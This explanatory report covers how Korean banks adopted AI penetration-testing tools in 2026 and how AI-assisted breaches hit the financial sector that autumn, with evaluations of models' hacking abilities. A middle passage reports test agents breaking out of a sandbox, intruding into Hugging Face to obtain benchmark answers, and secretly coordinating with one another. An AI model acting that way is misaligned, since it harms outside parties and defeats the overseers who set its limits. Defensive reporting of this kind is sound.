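# How Korean banks prepared for autonomous AI hacking in 2026, and how those defences fared

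## What did Korean banks do in July 2026?

On 29 July 2026 the Korea Times, an English-language newspaper in Seoul, reported that South Korea's large banks were adopting artificial intelligence (AI) security tools. AI programs had recently proved able to find a weakness in a computer system and break in through it with little human help, and the banks wanted to find their own weaknesses first. In *Banks scramble to respond to autonomous AI hacking threats*, Lee (2026) reported that industry officials spoke of an "AI versus AI" era, in which attackers use AI to break in and defenders use it to detect flaws beforehand.

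The four companies in the story were at different stages. In May, Woori Financial Group launched Xint, a platform that tests the group's own systems by attacking them. Shinhan Bank had been running similar tests with generative AI since June. Hana Financial Group was rolling out its own AI security framework in phases, and KB Kookmin Bank was still building its inspection system.

At that time, Korean financial firms had reported no major case of autonomous AI hacking, meaning an intrusion in which an AI program does most of the searching, choosing and exploiting. Nine weeks later, on 30 September, the first of a long series of data breaches at Korean financial firms came to light, and investigators found traces of an AI attack tool.

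### The banks and the bodies that oversee them

The five main commercial banks in this report are KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana, Woori and NH NongHyup. Each belongs to a financial group whose holding company also owns other businesses, such as a card company, an insurer or a securities firm. *FSC chief urges top financial groups to brace for AI-era hacking* (Kim, 2026) lists the same five names as the country's major financial holding companies. NH NongHyup is not among the July examples, but it faced the same attackers in the autumn.

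Two of the July announcements came from financial groups (Woori and Hana) and two from banks (Shinhan and KB Kookmin). The difference matters because it affects which companies are protected. A tool that a group adopts may also cover its card company and insurer, or it may start with the bank and reach the others much later. A bank's own programme need not extend to its sister companies at all. *FSC Chairman Holds Meeting with Financial Holding Companies* (2026) reports that on 10 June the chairman of the Financial Services Commission had already asked the heads of the five groups to oversee hacking tests at each subsidiary and to keep investing until every subsidiary had adequate defences against AI attacks.

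KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana and Woori spent a combined 1.81 trillion won on IT in 2025, according to Financial News' *The Four Major Banks to Invest KRW 1.8 Trillion* (2026). That figure covers everything from servers to staff, and security is only part of it.

Three bodies share the work of keeping the sector secure. The Financial Services Commission (FSC) is a government agency that makes financial policy, drafts laws and regulations, and licenses financial firms. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) inspects those firms under the FSC's direction. Devex's directory entry *Financial Services Commission (South Korea)* traces both to the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and dates the FSC's predecessor to April 1998 and the FSS to January 1999. FSC staff are civil servants, while The Asia Business Daily describes the FSS as a private organisation that performs public duties and hires much like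 an ordinary company.

The Financial Security Institute (FSI) tests firms' systems and advises them on repairs. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute to Conduct Security Inspections on 178 Financial Companies*, the FSI's plan for 2026 called for checks against 869 items, up from 789 the year before, and for a new unit of "white-hat" hackers, specialists who break into systems with the owner's permission.

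The three bodies divided the work in 2026. In May the Financial Services Commission (FSC) announced in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) that it would relax network separation, the rule that keeps financial firms' internal systems cut off from the internet, so that banks could use outside AI services for security. It also assigned the FSI to check up to 17 firms that had not applied for the relaxation. In September the FSS summoned the security chiefs of major financial companies and told them to strengthen their response systems, according to Financial News' *Prepare for AI Hacking Threats* (2026). After the breaches, FSS and FSI staff went to the affected firms together to work out how the intruders had got in.

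### How an intruder gets in: a loan website

Suppose a bank runs a website for its loan agents, the outside salespeople who bring it borrowers. An agent logs in and opens a customer's application at a web address ending in 5001. The agent changes the number to 5002, and the site shows the name, phone number, income and loan limit of another agent's customer. The site checked that the agent had logged in, but not whether the agent was allowed to see that record.

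That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software, settings or access rules that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An old account that nobody closed or a server that nobody updated can do as much harm as faulty code. Large banks run many websites and apps, and each new feature can introduce another flaw.

A bank can look for these flaws by commissioning a penetration test, an authorised attack on its own systems. The tester tries what an intruder would try, including changing the number in the address, and reports what worked so that the bank can fix it. Testers use the same techniques as criminals and differ mainly in having permission, so thieves can also use software made for testers. Both Xint, the platform that Woori adopted, and ARTEX, the Chinese-language program whose traces investigators found after the autumn breaches, are penetration-testing tools.

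Testers have long used automatic scanners, which compare a system with a list of known flaws. A scanner may well miss the loan website's problem, because the page works exactly as its programmer wrote it and matches nothing on the list. To find it, someone has to understand that the number stands for a customer and wonder what happens if it changes. An AI agent can do this. It is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, plans steps, uses software tools and acts on the results with little human direction. On the loan website, the agent would recognise the number as a record identifier, use a tool to request the next one, then read the response and decide whether to continue or try something else. A Woori official drew much the same contrast in July, saying that Xint looks for complex attack paths as well as known flaws.

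AI saves attackers labour. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) describes the traditional sequence, in which hackers identify a target, probe its network, find a vulnerability and work out how to exploit it. AI agents can do much of this work and can pursue several routes more quickly than a person could. The amount of human direction varies. People may use "AI hacking" to describe both an operator who picks the target and approves every step and one who gives the agent a list of addresses and comes back for the results.

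What an intruder can take depends on where the flaw is. A bank's core network holds the accounts and carries out transactions, and banks protect it most heavily. Employees, contractors and loan agents use separate supporting systems in their daily work, and the loan website is one of these. Someone who breaks into it cannot simply transfer money out of a customer's account. But the site needs personal data to work, so it holds names, incomes and identity numbers behind weaker protection. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University in Seoul, told Lee that the autumn attackers got in this way, "through a window" rather than by the front door.

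### Why Korean finance attracts attackers

In July, before any major AI attack had occurred, officials justified preparing for one by saying that Korea's financial system is highly digital and so offers criminals a great deal to steal. One banking official pointed to mobile services that combine many financial functions and so gather more sensitive data in one place. The FSI cited the spread of these "super apps", as Koreans call them, when it planned security checks on 288 mobile apps at 32 companies in 2026. In April, *Korean financial firms brace for AI-driven cyber risks from Mythos* (Jun, 2026) had already reported concern that links between financial systems would magnify the effect of an attack.

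The data is valuable even to a thief who never touches an account. Korean financial firms hold resident registration numbers, the national identity numbers that people use for official and financial business. A caller who knows a person's registration number, income and loan limit can convincingly pose as a bank employee. After the autumn breaches, the Financial Services Commission (2026) warned the public about phishing and loan scams that use leaked information.

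The sector had also faced conventional hacking before the autumn. Financial companies had reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and investigators had identified the attackers in only two of them, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). One was a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment. It disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance for 64 hours. Another ransomware group attacked Baro Savings Bank in April 2026. Choi (2026), in *Hacking attempts on BOK, state lenders top 1 million*, reports more than a million attempts on the central bank and three state lenders in the first nine months of 2026. This is weaker evidence than the 18 cases, because a count of attempts does not show how many came close to succeeding.

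The largest recent thefts of Korean personal data happened outside banking. In 2025 a breach at Coupang, the country's dominant online retailer, affected 33 million users, and in June 2026 a breach at Tving, a video streaming service, affected nearly 40 million. South Korea has about 52 million people, so either breach could have affected most adults. Shinhan Bank said it lost the data of about 25,000 customers in the autumn.

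Breaches of that size also affect banks, because fraudsters can use a retailer's customer list to impersonate a bank. The Korea Times (2025) reported that after the Coupang breach, Hana expanded its fraud detection and tightened the security of in-person transactions, while NH NongHyup increased its monitoring and sent customers more warnings. The authorities meanwhile urged people to sign up for a service that blocks new loans and accounts in their name.

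Lee Chan-jin, the governor of the FSS, said technical error was not the only cause of the run of breaches. In December 2025, at the governor's first press conference, Lee called security investment by Korean companies "extremely low" even by the international average, as The Korea Times (2025) reported. The remark covered companies in general, but two of the four firms that prompted it, the credit card issuer Lotte Card and the cryptocurrency exchange Upbit, handled people's money.

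### Timeline, April to November 2026

- April: The FSC, the FSS, the FSI and financial firms' security chiefs formed a taskforce on AI cyber threats, according to the Financial Services Commission.
- 17 April: Jun reported heightened vigilance in Korean finance over Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that could find and exploit flaws by itself.
- 13 May: The presidential National Security Office convened ministries over AI hacking and planned a joint response team, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Security Office Holds Meeting to Review AI Hacking Threats*.
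- May: Woori Financial Group launched Xint, as Lee reported.
- 22 May: The FSC discussed with security chiefs its plan to ease network separation for AI security tools, according to the Financial Services Commission.
- June: Shinhan Bank began penetration tests with generative AI, as Lee reported.
- 10 June: The FSC's chairman met the heads of the five financial groups, according to the Financial Services Commission.
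- 22 June: New AI guidelines for finance were due to take effect, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026).
- 29 July: The Korea Times published Lee's story on the banks' AI security tools.
- 9 September: The FSS summoned security chiefs from across the sector, according to Financial News.
- 30 September: The first breaches came to light, according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*.
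- 1 October: Shinhan Bank disclosed its breach, as Lee (2026), in *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks*, reported.
- 2 October: KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan Bank disclosed breaches, as Lee also reported.
- 4 October: President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation, according to Lee.
- 5 October: The count stood at seven firms and more than 67,000 people, according to Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*.
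- 6 October: The FSC and the FSS issued a consumer alert about phishing, according to the Financial Services Commission.
- 8 October: Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reported that the US security company CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese-speaking attacker with a financial motive.
- 10 October: ARTEX's developer was ending public releases and updates of the code, according to 한 (2026), in *한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'···개발자, 공개·업데이트 중단*.
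- 11 October: Demand deposits at the five largest lenders stood at 655.4 trillion won, down from 675.5 trillion on 30 September, according to Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*.
- 14 October: The official count rose to 16 firms and about 100,000 records, and Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reported security deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms under review.
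- 19 October: The chiefs of the five banks faced questions in the National Assembly, as Lee (2026), in *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks*, reported.
- 29 October: The attacks had spread to securities firms, insurers and the cryptocurrency industry, according to ETNews' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026).
- 5 November: The Financial Services Commission counted 40 incidents at 37 firms between 30 September and 3 November, with about 473,000 records exposed.
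- 9 November: Large banks planned sharply higher security budgets for 2027, and KB Kookmin's count of affected customers had grown from 119 to 2,210, according to Lee (2026), in *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree*.

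## What had AI systems done by July 2026 to alarm the banks?

Two events abroad caused the banks' concern in July. As Lee reported, Anthropic had earlier in the year demonstrated an autonomous AI system that could get past security defences with far less human help than previous models needed. Lee did not name the system, but the description fits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April and which Korean regulators named in their own warnings that spring. Then, in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

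### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not specifically train to hack. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Within a few weeks, they had used it to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

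Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and instead gave it to organisations that could use it for defence, through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The 11 launch partners included Microsoft, Google and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. None of the launch partners was Korean, and Korean banks' access to such models later became a separate issue.

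The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess and wrote up what it found. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. A person chose the program to attack, and the model usually did the rest without human help.

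One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

To break in, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working way to use the flaw. Mythos Preview was much better at producing exploits than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. In a separate test on open-source software, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run code on someone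 else's machine and had a complete exploit the next morning.

Outsiders could not check most of these findings in April. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest so that criminals could not use them. Reviewers it had hired examined 198 of the model's reports by hand, and their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

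### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end". The agents entered through the systems that process users' datasets, collected credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets on its platform. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently among the first documented cyberattacks led by an AI agent.

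Hugging Face did not know who had sent the agents. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. The company had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to write exploits for real flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and had given them no direct internet access. The models found flaws in OpenAI's research systems, got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. No one had told the models to attack another company.

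In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that an internal research model, never intended for release, had done most of the damage. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. Most were stuck on very hard problems, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first run code on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had found and disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

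Hugging Face had caught the agents partly by using AI. A language model that sorts its security alerts flagged the intrusion, and other AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 logged events in hours, a job that the company said would usually take days. The commercial models that the company tried first had blocked its requests, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

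Like OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, lost control of a test. AISI disclosed that in ten of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet.

### How Korea reacted, April to July

Korean officials had been reacting to Mythos for three months before the Hugging Face break-in. On 13 April, six days after Anthropic's announcement, Financial News' *Ultra-Powerful AI ‘Mythos’ Triggers Global Cybersecurity and Financial Alarm* (2026) reported that US and UK financial regulators had called emergency meetings about the model.

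On 30 April, the FSS announced two rounds of blind penetration tests for 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Expands Blind Penetration Testing for Financial Sector to Twice a Year*. In a blind test, the testers attack a firm without telling it when. The first round, which the FSS ran with the FSI, was due in May and June. The programme also included "AI red teaming" for the first time; a red team plays the attacker in an exercise.

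On 22 May Kwon Dae-young, vice chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), told the security chiefs of major financial companies that no measure could make their firms entirely immune to threats from advanced AI, according to the FSC's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (2026). He said they therefore needed to practise "cyber hygiene" regularly. The term covers routine work such as installing updates and closing unused accounts. The FSC reported that at the 10 June meeting with the five financial groups, its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, named Claude Mythos as a major threat and asked the groups to join AI security tests that the government was preparing and to act on the results.

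Woori and Shinhan had both started their own programmes by June, so the Hugging Face incident cannot have prompted either one. By the end of July, though, the incident had given the industry a real victim to cite.

### What independent tests measured

Anthropic and OpenAI were describing their own products, so it helps to look at outside tests. The most useful come from AISI, which has measured hacking ability since 2023 in two main ways. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

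The other is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to take over step by step. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network, and a full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" includes industrial control systems. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, has much stronger defences. The table shows how often models completed each attack.

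| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
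| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing. It measures a task's length by how long human experts take, or estimate it would take, and then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview solved all of the longest tasks on every attempt, but there were only six, each rated at eight hours or more, so the test could no longer measure the model's limit.

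Scores kept rising after July. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In cooperation with OpenAI, the security company Irregular tested the model on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest class, and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

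Zero Energy has no planted route either. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had found their own route through it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

### From a test network to a bank

In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The test ranges had no security staff to respond to an attack, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Large banks have staff watching their systems, so the spring results gave little evidence about whether AI could reach a bank's core network. The results were more relevant to less protected supporting systems, such as the loan agents' website, though a real intruder would first have to gain the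 access that the models were given at the start.

This objection applies less to Zero Energy, whose machines ran security software and whose design the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review, but no staff or AI responded to the attack. Zorz lists other limits that AISI acknowledged: the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, the software lacked the latest updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. These differences may explain why GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardened network but not Irregular's hardened targets.

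Sceptics also doubted that Mythos was as large an advance as Anthropic suggested. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the public evidence in June. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited code library, reported that Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored similarly to Mythos on many tests and that its release had led to no catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also argued that the latest models' gains followed long-term trends and were not a sudden jump.

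Companies that had used the model to defend their own software were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated it equal to elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos and other leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. These companies were Anthropic's partners, but the public count of serious flaws also rose. At 21 notable organisations, the number on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

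Epoch AI did not take that surge as proof of a better model, because Project Glasswing had also funded much more searching for flaws. It concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The improvement over earlier models at finding flaws was less clear.

The sceptics' case is not very reassuring for banks, because if older and cheaper models could already find most of the same flaws, more attackers already had that ability. When a software company publishes a fix, an attacker can also study it to learn what was wrong, then target everyone who has not installed it. Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the core of Windows to Mythos Preview, without the source code, and the model built eight complete attacks that turned an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic's public models could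 also build some exploits once the company turned off their safeguards. A bank that takes weeks to test and install an update therefore runs a greater risk than it used to.

The Hugging Face incident is better evidence than a test on a cyber range, because the agents broke into a working company that was defending itself. It is still an imperfect guide to how a bank would fare, because Hugging Face processes files that strangers upload, which gave the agents a way in that few banks would have. The agents also had a leading laboratory's computing power and an unreleased model.

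An ordinary criminal would more likely use an open-weight model, whose safeguards are easy to remove. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt on a range cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, anyone would be able to download a model as capable as Mythos Preview sometime between August and November 2026, but AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jump in capability as quickly.

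## What did each bank adopt, and how much of its testing did AI do?

Two of the four companies in the July story were already testing their systems with AI. But Korean banks as a whole used AI agents in only nine of the 78 penetration tests they ran from January to August 2026, according to the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS).

The table sets out what Lee reported about the four companies on 29 July.

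| Company | Programme | Stage | Results disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woori Financial Group | Xint, an AI penetration-testing platform | In use since May | Faster assessments, and flaws that earlier tests had missed |
| Shinhan Bank | Penetration tests with generative AI | In use since June | None |
| Hana Financial Group | Hana AI Security Framework | Phased rollout under way | None |
| KB Kookmin Bank | AI-based security inspection system | Still being built | None |

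### Woori's Xint

Xint comes from Theori, a Korean security company that specialises in penetration testing. Theori's clients include Google, Microsoft and Samsung Electronics. Woori uses a version called Xint Web, which does black-box testing, meaning that it attacks a website from outside without seeing the source code. A user enters a web address, and AI agents explore the site and look for a way in. Theori said that Woori was the first Korean financial group to adopt an AI penetration-testing product (방, 2026, *티오리, 우리금융그룹에 AI 모의해킹 '진트 웹' 공급*).

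The two companies' accounts give different starting dates. Lee dated Woori's launch to May. Theori announced on 3 August that it had supplied Xint Web and that continuous checks had begun. Neither that announcement nor an English statement two days later from Xint (2026), the name under which Theori markets the product abroad, mentioned May. But Woori must have been using Xint before August, because one of its officials told Lee in July that the platform had already found flaws. Most likely, Woori began using it in May, perhaps on a few systems, and moved to continuous checks of its main web applications around the start of August. Even then, Woori described establishing those checks as unfinished work. The difference matters for judging the tool, because Woori had more than four months to use Xint before the first breaches came to light on 30 September, but only about eight weeks of announced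 continuous checking.

Woori says that Xint cut a security assessment from about two weeks to less than 12 hours, a figure that Theori's announcement did not repeat. The size of the saving depends on what Woori measured. Xint would be at least 28 times faster if two weeks means 336 calendar hours, but about seven times faster if it means ten eight-hour working days. The earlier figure might also include planning the test and writing the report, while the new one might cover only the software's running time. Lee did not report how many websites an assessment covered, or whether employees still had to check the results.

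Even the smaller saving would change how a bank can use testing. If a bank adds a flawed feature to its loan website a week after a test, and the next test is six months away, an intruder has most of that time to find the flaw before the bank does. A test that takes less than 12 hours can run overnight after every change. Theori made a similar argument for continuous checks, pointing out that banks' online services are open day and night, while ordinary inspections are periodic.

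The official who spoke to Lee also said that Xint had found vulnerabilities that previous tests had missed, but did not say how many or how serious they were. A new test often finds something the last one missed, whoever runs it, because the software has changed or the second tester tries different things. To show that Xint was better than Woori's human testers, the group would have to have both test the same systems at the same time and compare what they found.

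Neither announcement lists the "main web applications" that Xint checks. They would surely include a bank's public website, but might not include a website for loan agents. Xint starts from the addresses its users enter, so it might never examine a site that Woori left out.

### Shinhan, Hana and KB Kookmin

Shinhan disclosed much less about its programme than Woori did. The bank said it wanted to improve how it finds flaws and responds to incidents. Lee's story does not name the model or the supplier.

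"Generative AI" is a broader term than "AI agent". A tester who asks a chatbot for attack code but decides every step themselves is using generative AI without an agent. Shinhan's description fits testing with or without an agent, so its tests may or may not be among the nine in the FSS figures.

Hana's plan was the broadest of the four. The Hana AI Security Framework is meant to apply AI throughout the group's security work, which would include looking for flaws, watching for attacks and responding to them. Hana was developing the framework in-house and did not say which parts were already working, so the July announcement is weak evidence that AI was protecting any particular system.

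Lee also reported that Hana was the first financial institution selected for government tests of generative AI in security. In June the FSS gave ten firms, including the banks of Hana, Shinhan and Woori, a year's exemption from network separation for security work, according to 김 (2026), in *보안목적 AI '망분리 의무' 적용 안한다…금융사 10곳에 비조치의견서 발급*. "First" therefore probably means that Hana was one of several firms in the first round.

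KB Kookmin was the furthest behind. Its inspection system was meant to protect customers' data, and the bank hoped to develop more advanced technology later, but it gave no completion date. KB Kookmin was also not among the ten exempted firms, although its sister company KB Securities was. This report therefore counts the system as a plan as of July 2026, not as a defence in place.

### NongHyup, the internet-only banks and other firms

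NH NongHyup Bank was in a similar position to KB Kookmin. It had no exemption in the first round, although its sister company NH Investment & Securities did. The FSS figures show that NongHyup did not use an AI agent in any penetration test in 2026 up to August, though it may have used AI elsewhere in its security work. In October, after the breaches, its chief executive and those of the other four banks promised the National Assembly stronger AI-based security (류, 2026, *5대 은행장, 잇단 해킹에 보안 강화 약속…AI 대응 확대*).

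김's list also includes KakaoBank (one of Korea's three internet-only banks), Mirae Asset Securities, the insurers Samsung Fire & Marine and Hanwha Life, and the card company Hyundai Card. This suggests they were interested, but an exemption only permits a firm to use a tool, and a firm could hold one for months without putting anything into operation.

At least some of the ten did use theirs. By early September the regulators had reviewed the first round and reported that advanced AI models could analyse millions of lines of source code within hours, with consistent results whatever the skill of the security staff using them (도, 2026, *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*). 도 did not report which firms had run these analyses or how many flaws they had found. The regulators were already widening the scheme, so their review suggests that the method was practical but is not an independent measure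 of its quality.

### Nine tests out of 78

The most useful check on the July announcements is a set of penetration-testing figures for 20 banks, covering January to August 2026. The FSS gave them to the office of Park Sang-hyuk, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, and 박 and 서 (2026), in *[단독] "AI 해킹은 날뛰는데"..은행 모의해킹, 90%가 '구식'..사실상 속수무책*, published them on 5 October, five days after the first breaches came to light.

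| Type of bank | Banks | Penetration tests | Tests with AI agents | Share with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | KB Kookmin, Shinhan, Hana, Woori, SC First, Citibank Korea, iM Bank | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| Regional | BNK Busan, BNK Kyongnam, Gwangju, Jeonbuk, Jeju | 13 | 1 | 7.7% |
| Internet-only | KakaoBank, K bank, Toss Bank | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Special-purpose | Korea Development Bank, Industrial Bank of Korea, Export-Import Bank of Korea, NH NongHyup, Suhyup | 13 | 0 | 0% |
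| Total | 20 banks | 78 | 9 | 11.5% |

The FSS classifies NongHyup as a special-purpose bank, a type Korea set up under separate laws to serve particular needs such as farming, fishing or exports. Its size and everyday business are closer to those of the large commercial banks.

박 and 서 did not publish figures for each bank, but their totals for each type of bank show that at most eight of the 20 had tried an agent by the end of August. The seven commercial banks ran four agent tests, which could have involved at most four of them. The regional banks' single test involved one bank, and the internet-only banks' four tests could have involved all three. No bank had used an agent in a penetration test before 2026.

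박 and 서 linked the banks' new interest to attackers' use of AI. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had concluded that hackers went from experimenting with AI to using it in earnest during 2025. By that account, the banks began testing with agents only after criminals had started using AI against real targets.

The internet-only banks used agents in four of their eight tests. That 50% share appears to put them far ahead of the other banks, but the sample is small, and a single bank could have run all four. 박 and 서 also judged the internet-only banks better prepared than the others. These banks have no ordinary branches and depend on their apps, which gives them a strong reason to test often.

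An official in the financial security industry told 박 and 서 that regional banks could become a weak link because they have less money and fewer specialists than large banks. The figures on agents are weak evidence for this. The regional banks used an agent in one of their 13 tests, and using one in a second test would have raised their share to 15%, well above the commercial banks' 9%. The difference in the total number of tests is clearer. Over eight months, the commercial banks ran about six each and the regional banks between two and three. Some of that gap is expected, since smaller banks usually have fewer systems to test.

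The regional banks' one agent test took place outside the exemption scheme, since none of the ten firms exempted in June was a regional bank. The lack of an exemption therefore cannot fully explain why so few banks had tried testing with an agent.

### What the figures leave out

The headline of 박 and 서's story called 90% of the banks' penetration tests outdated and the banks practically helpless. The figures do not support so strong a claim, because they count every test equally. A test without an AI agent may involve skilled people who spend weeks on a system and understand how the bank works, while a test with one may be a brief trial on a single website.

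Continuous testing is especially hard to count. If Xint examines the same site every night for a month, the FSS could record one test or 30. The seven commercial banks together reported only four agent tests, so if Woori used Xint as often as its announcement implied, the total probably does not count each run separately. Agents' share of the testing could then be higher than 11.5%, at least when measured by hours of work or pages examined.

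The figures also leave out some uses of AI. A bank that asks a model to find flaws in its source code may not record the work as a penetration test, even though both look for the same weaknesses. AI that watches for intruders would not be counted either, so much of Hana's framework could be in operation without affecting the total. Because the figures cover only banks, they do not show whether Woori's card company or Hana's insurer had received any of the protection their groups announced.

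A count of tests also doesn't show whether anyone fixed what the testers found. Korean banks discover about 1,000 vulnerabilities a year and had left some of them unfixed into a third year, according to 서 and 박 (2026), in *[단독] 'AI 해킹, 발등의 불인데' 은행 매년 취약점 1000건 발생..일부 3년째 '방치'*. The banks had 4,777 vulnerabilities in all, according to FSS data reported by 서 and 박 (2026), in *AI 해킹 비상… 은행 4777건 취약점 드러났다 [금융권 전방위 해킹]*.

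This backlog limits what faster testing can achieve. If a bank finds flaws seven times as quickly but repairs them at the same rate, unrepaired flaws accumulate and an intruder can still use them. On 19 October, FSS governor Lee Chan-jin told the National Assembly that the regulator would expand penetration exercises that include AI-based intrusion, according to 임 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이찬진 "AI 침투 모의해킹 확대…금융사 보안 투자 강화 유도"*. More of these tests would raise the 11.5% figure, but customers would be safer only if the banks also repaired flaws faster.

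## How does AI penetration testing work, and how reliable is it?

Like a human tester, an AI penetration testing agent explores a system, guesses where it might be weak, checks each guess and reports the weaknesses it confirms. In independent tests from 2025 and 2026, AI agents found real flaws at low cost, but they raised more false alarms than professionals did and missed some flaws that most professionals caught. None of those tests covered Xint Web, the tool Woori uses, so the figures on its accuracy come from its supplier.

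### The steps of a test

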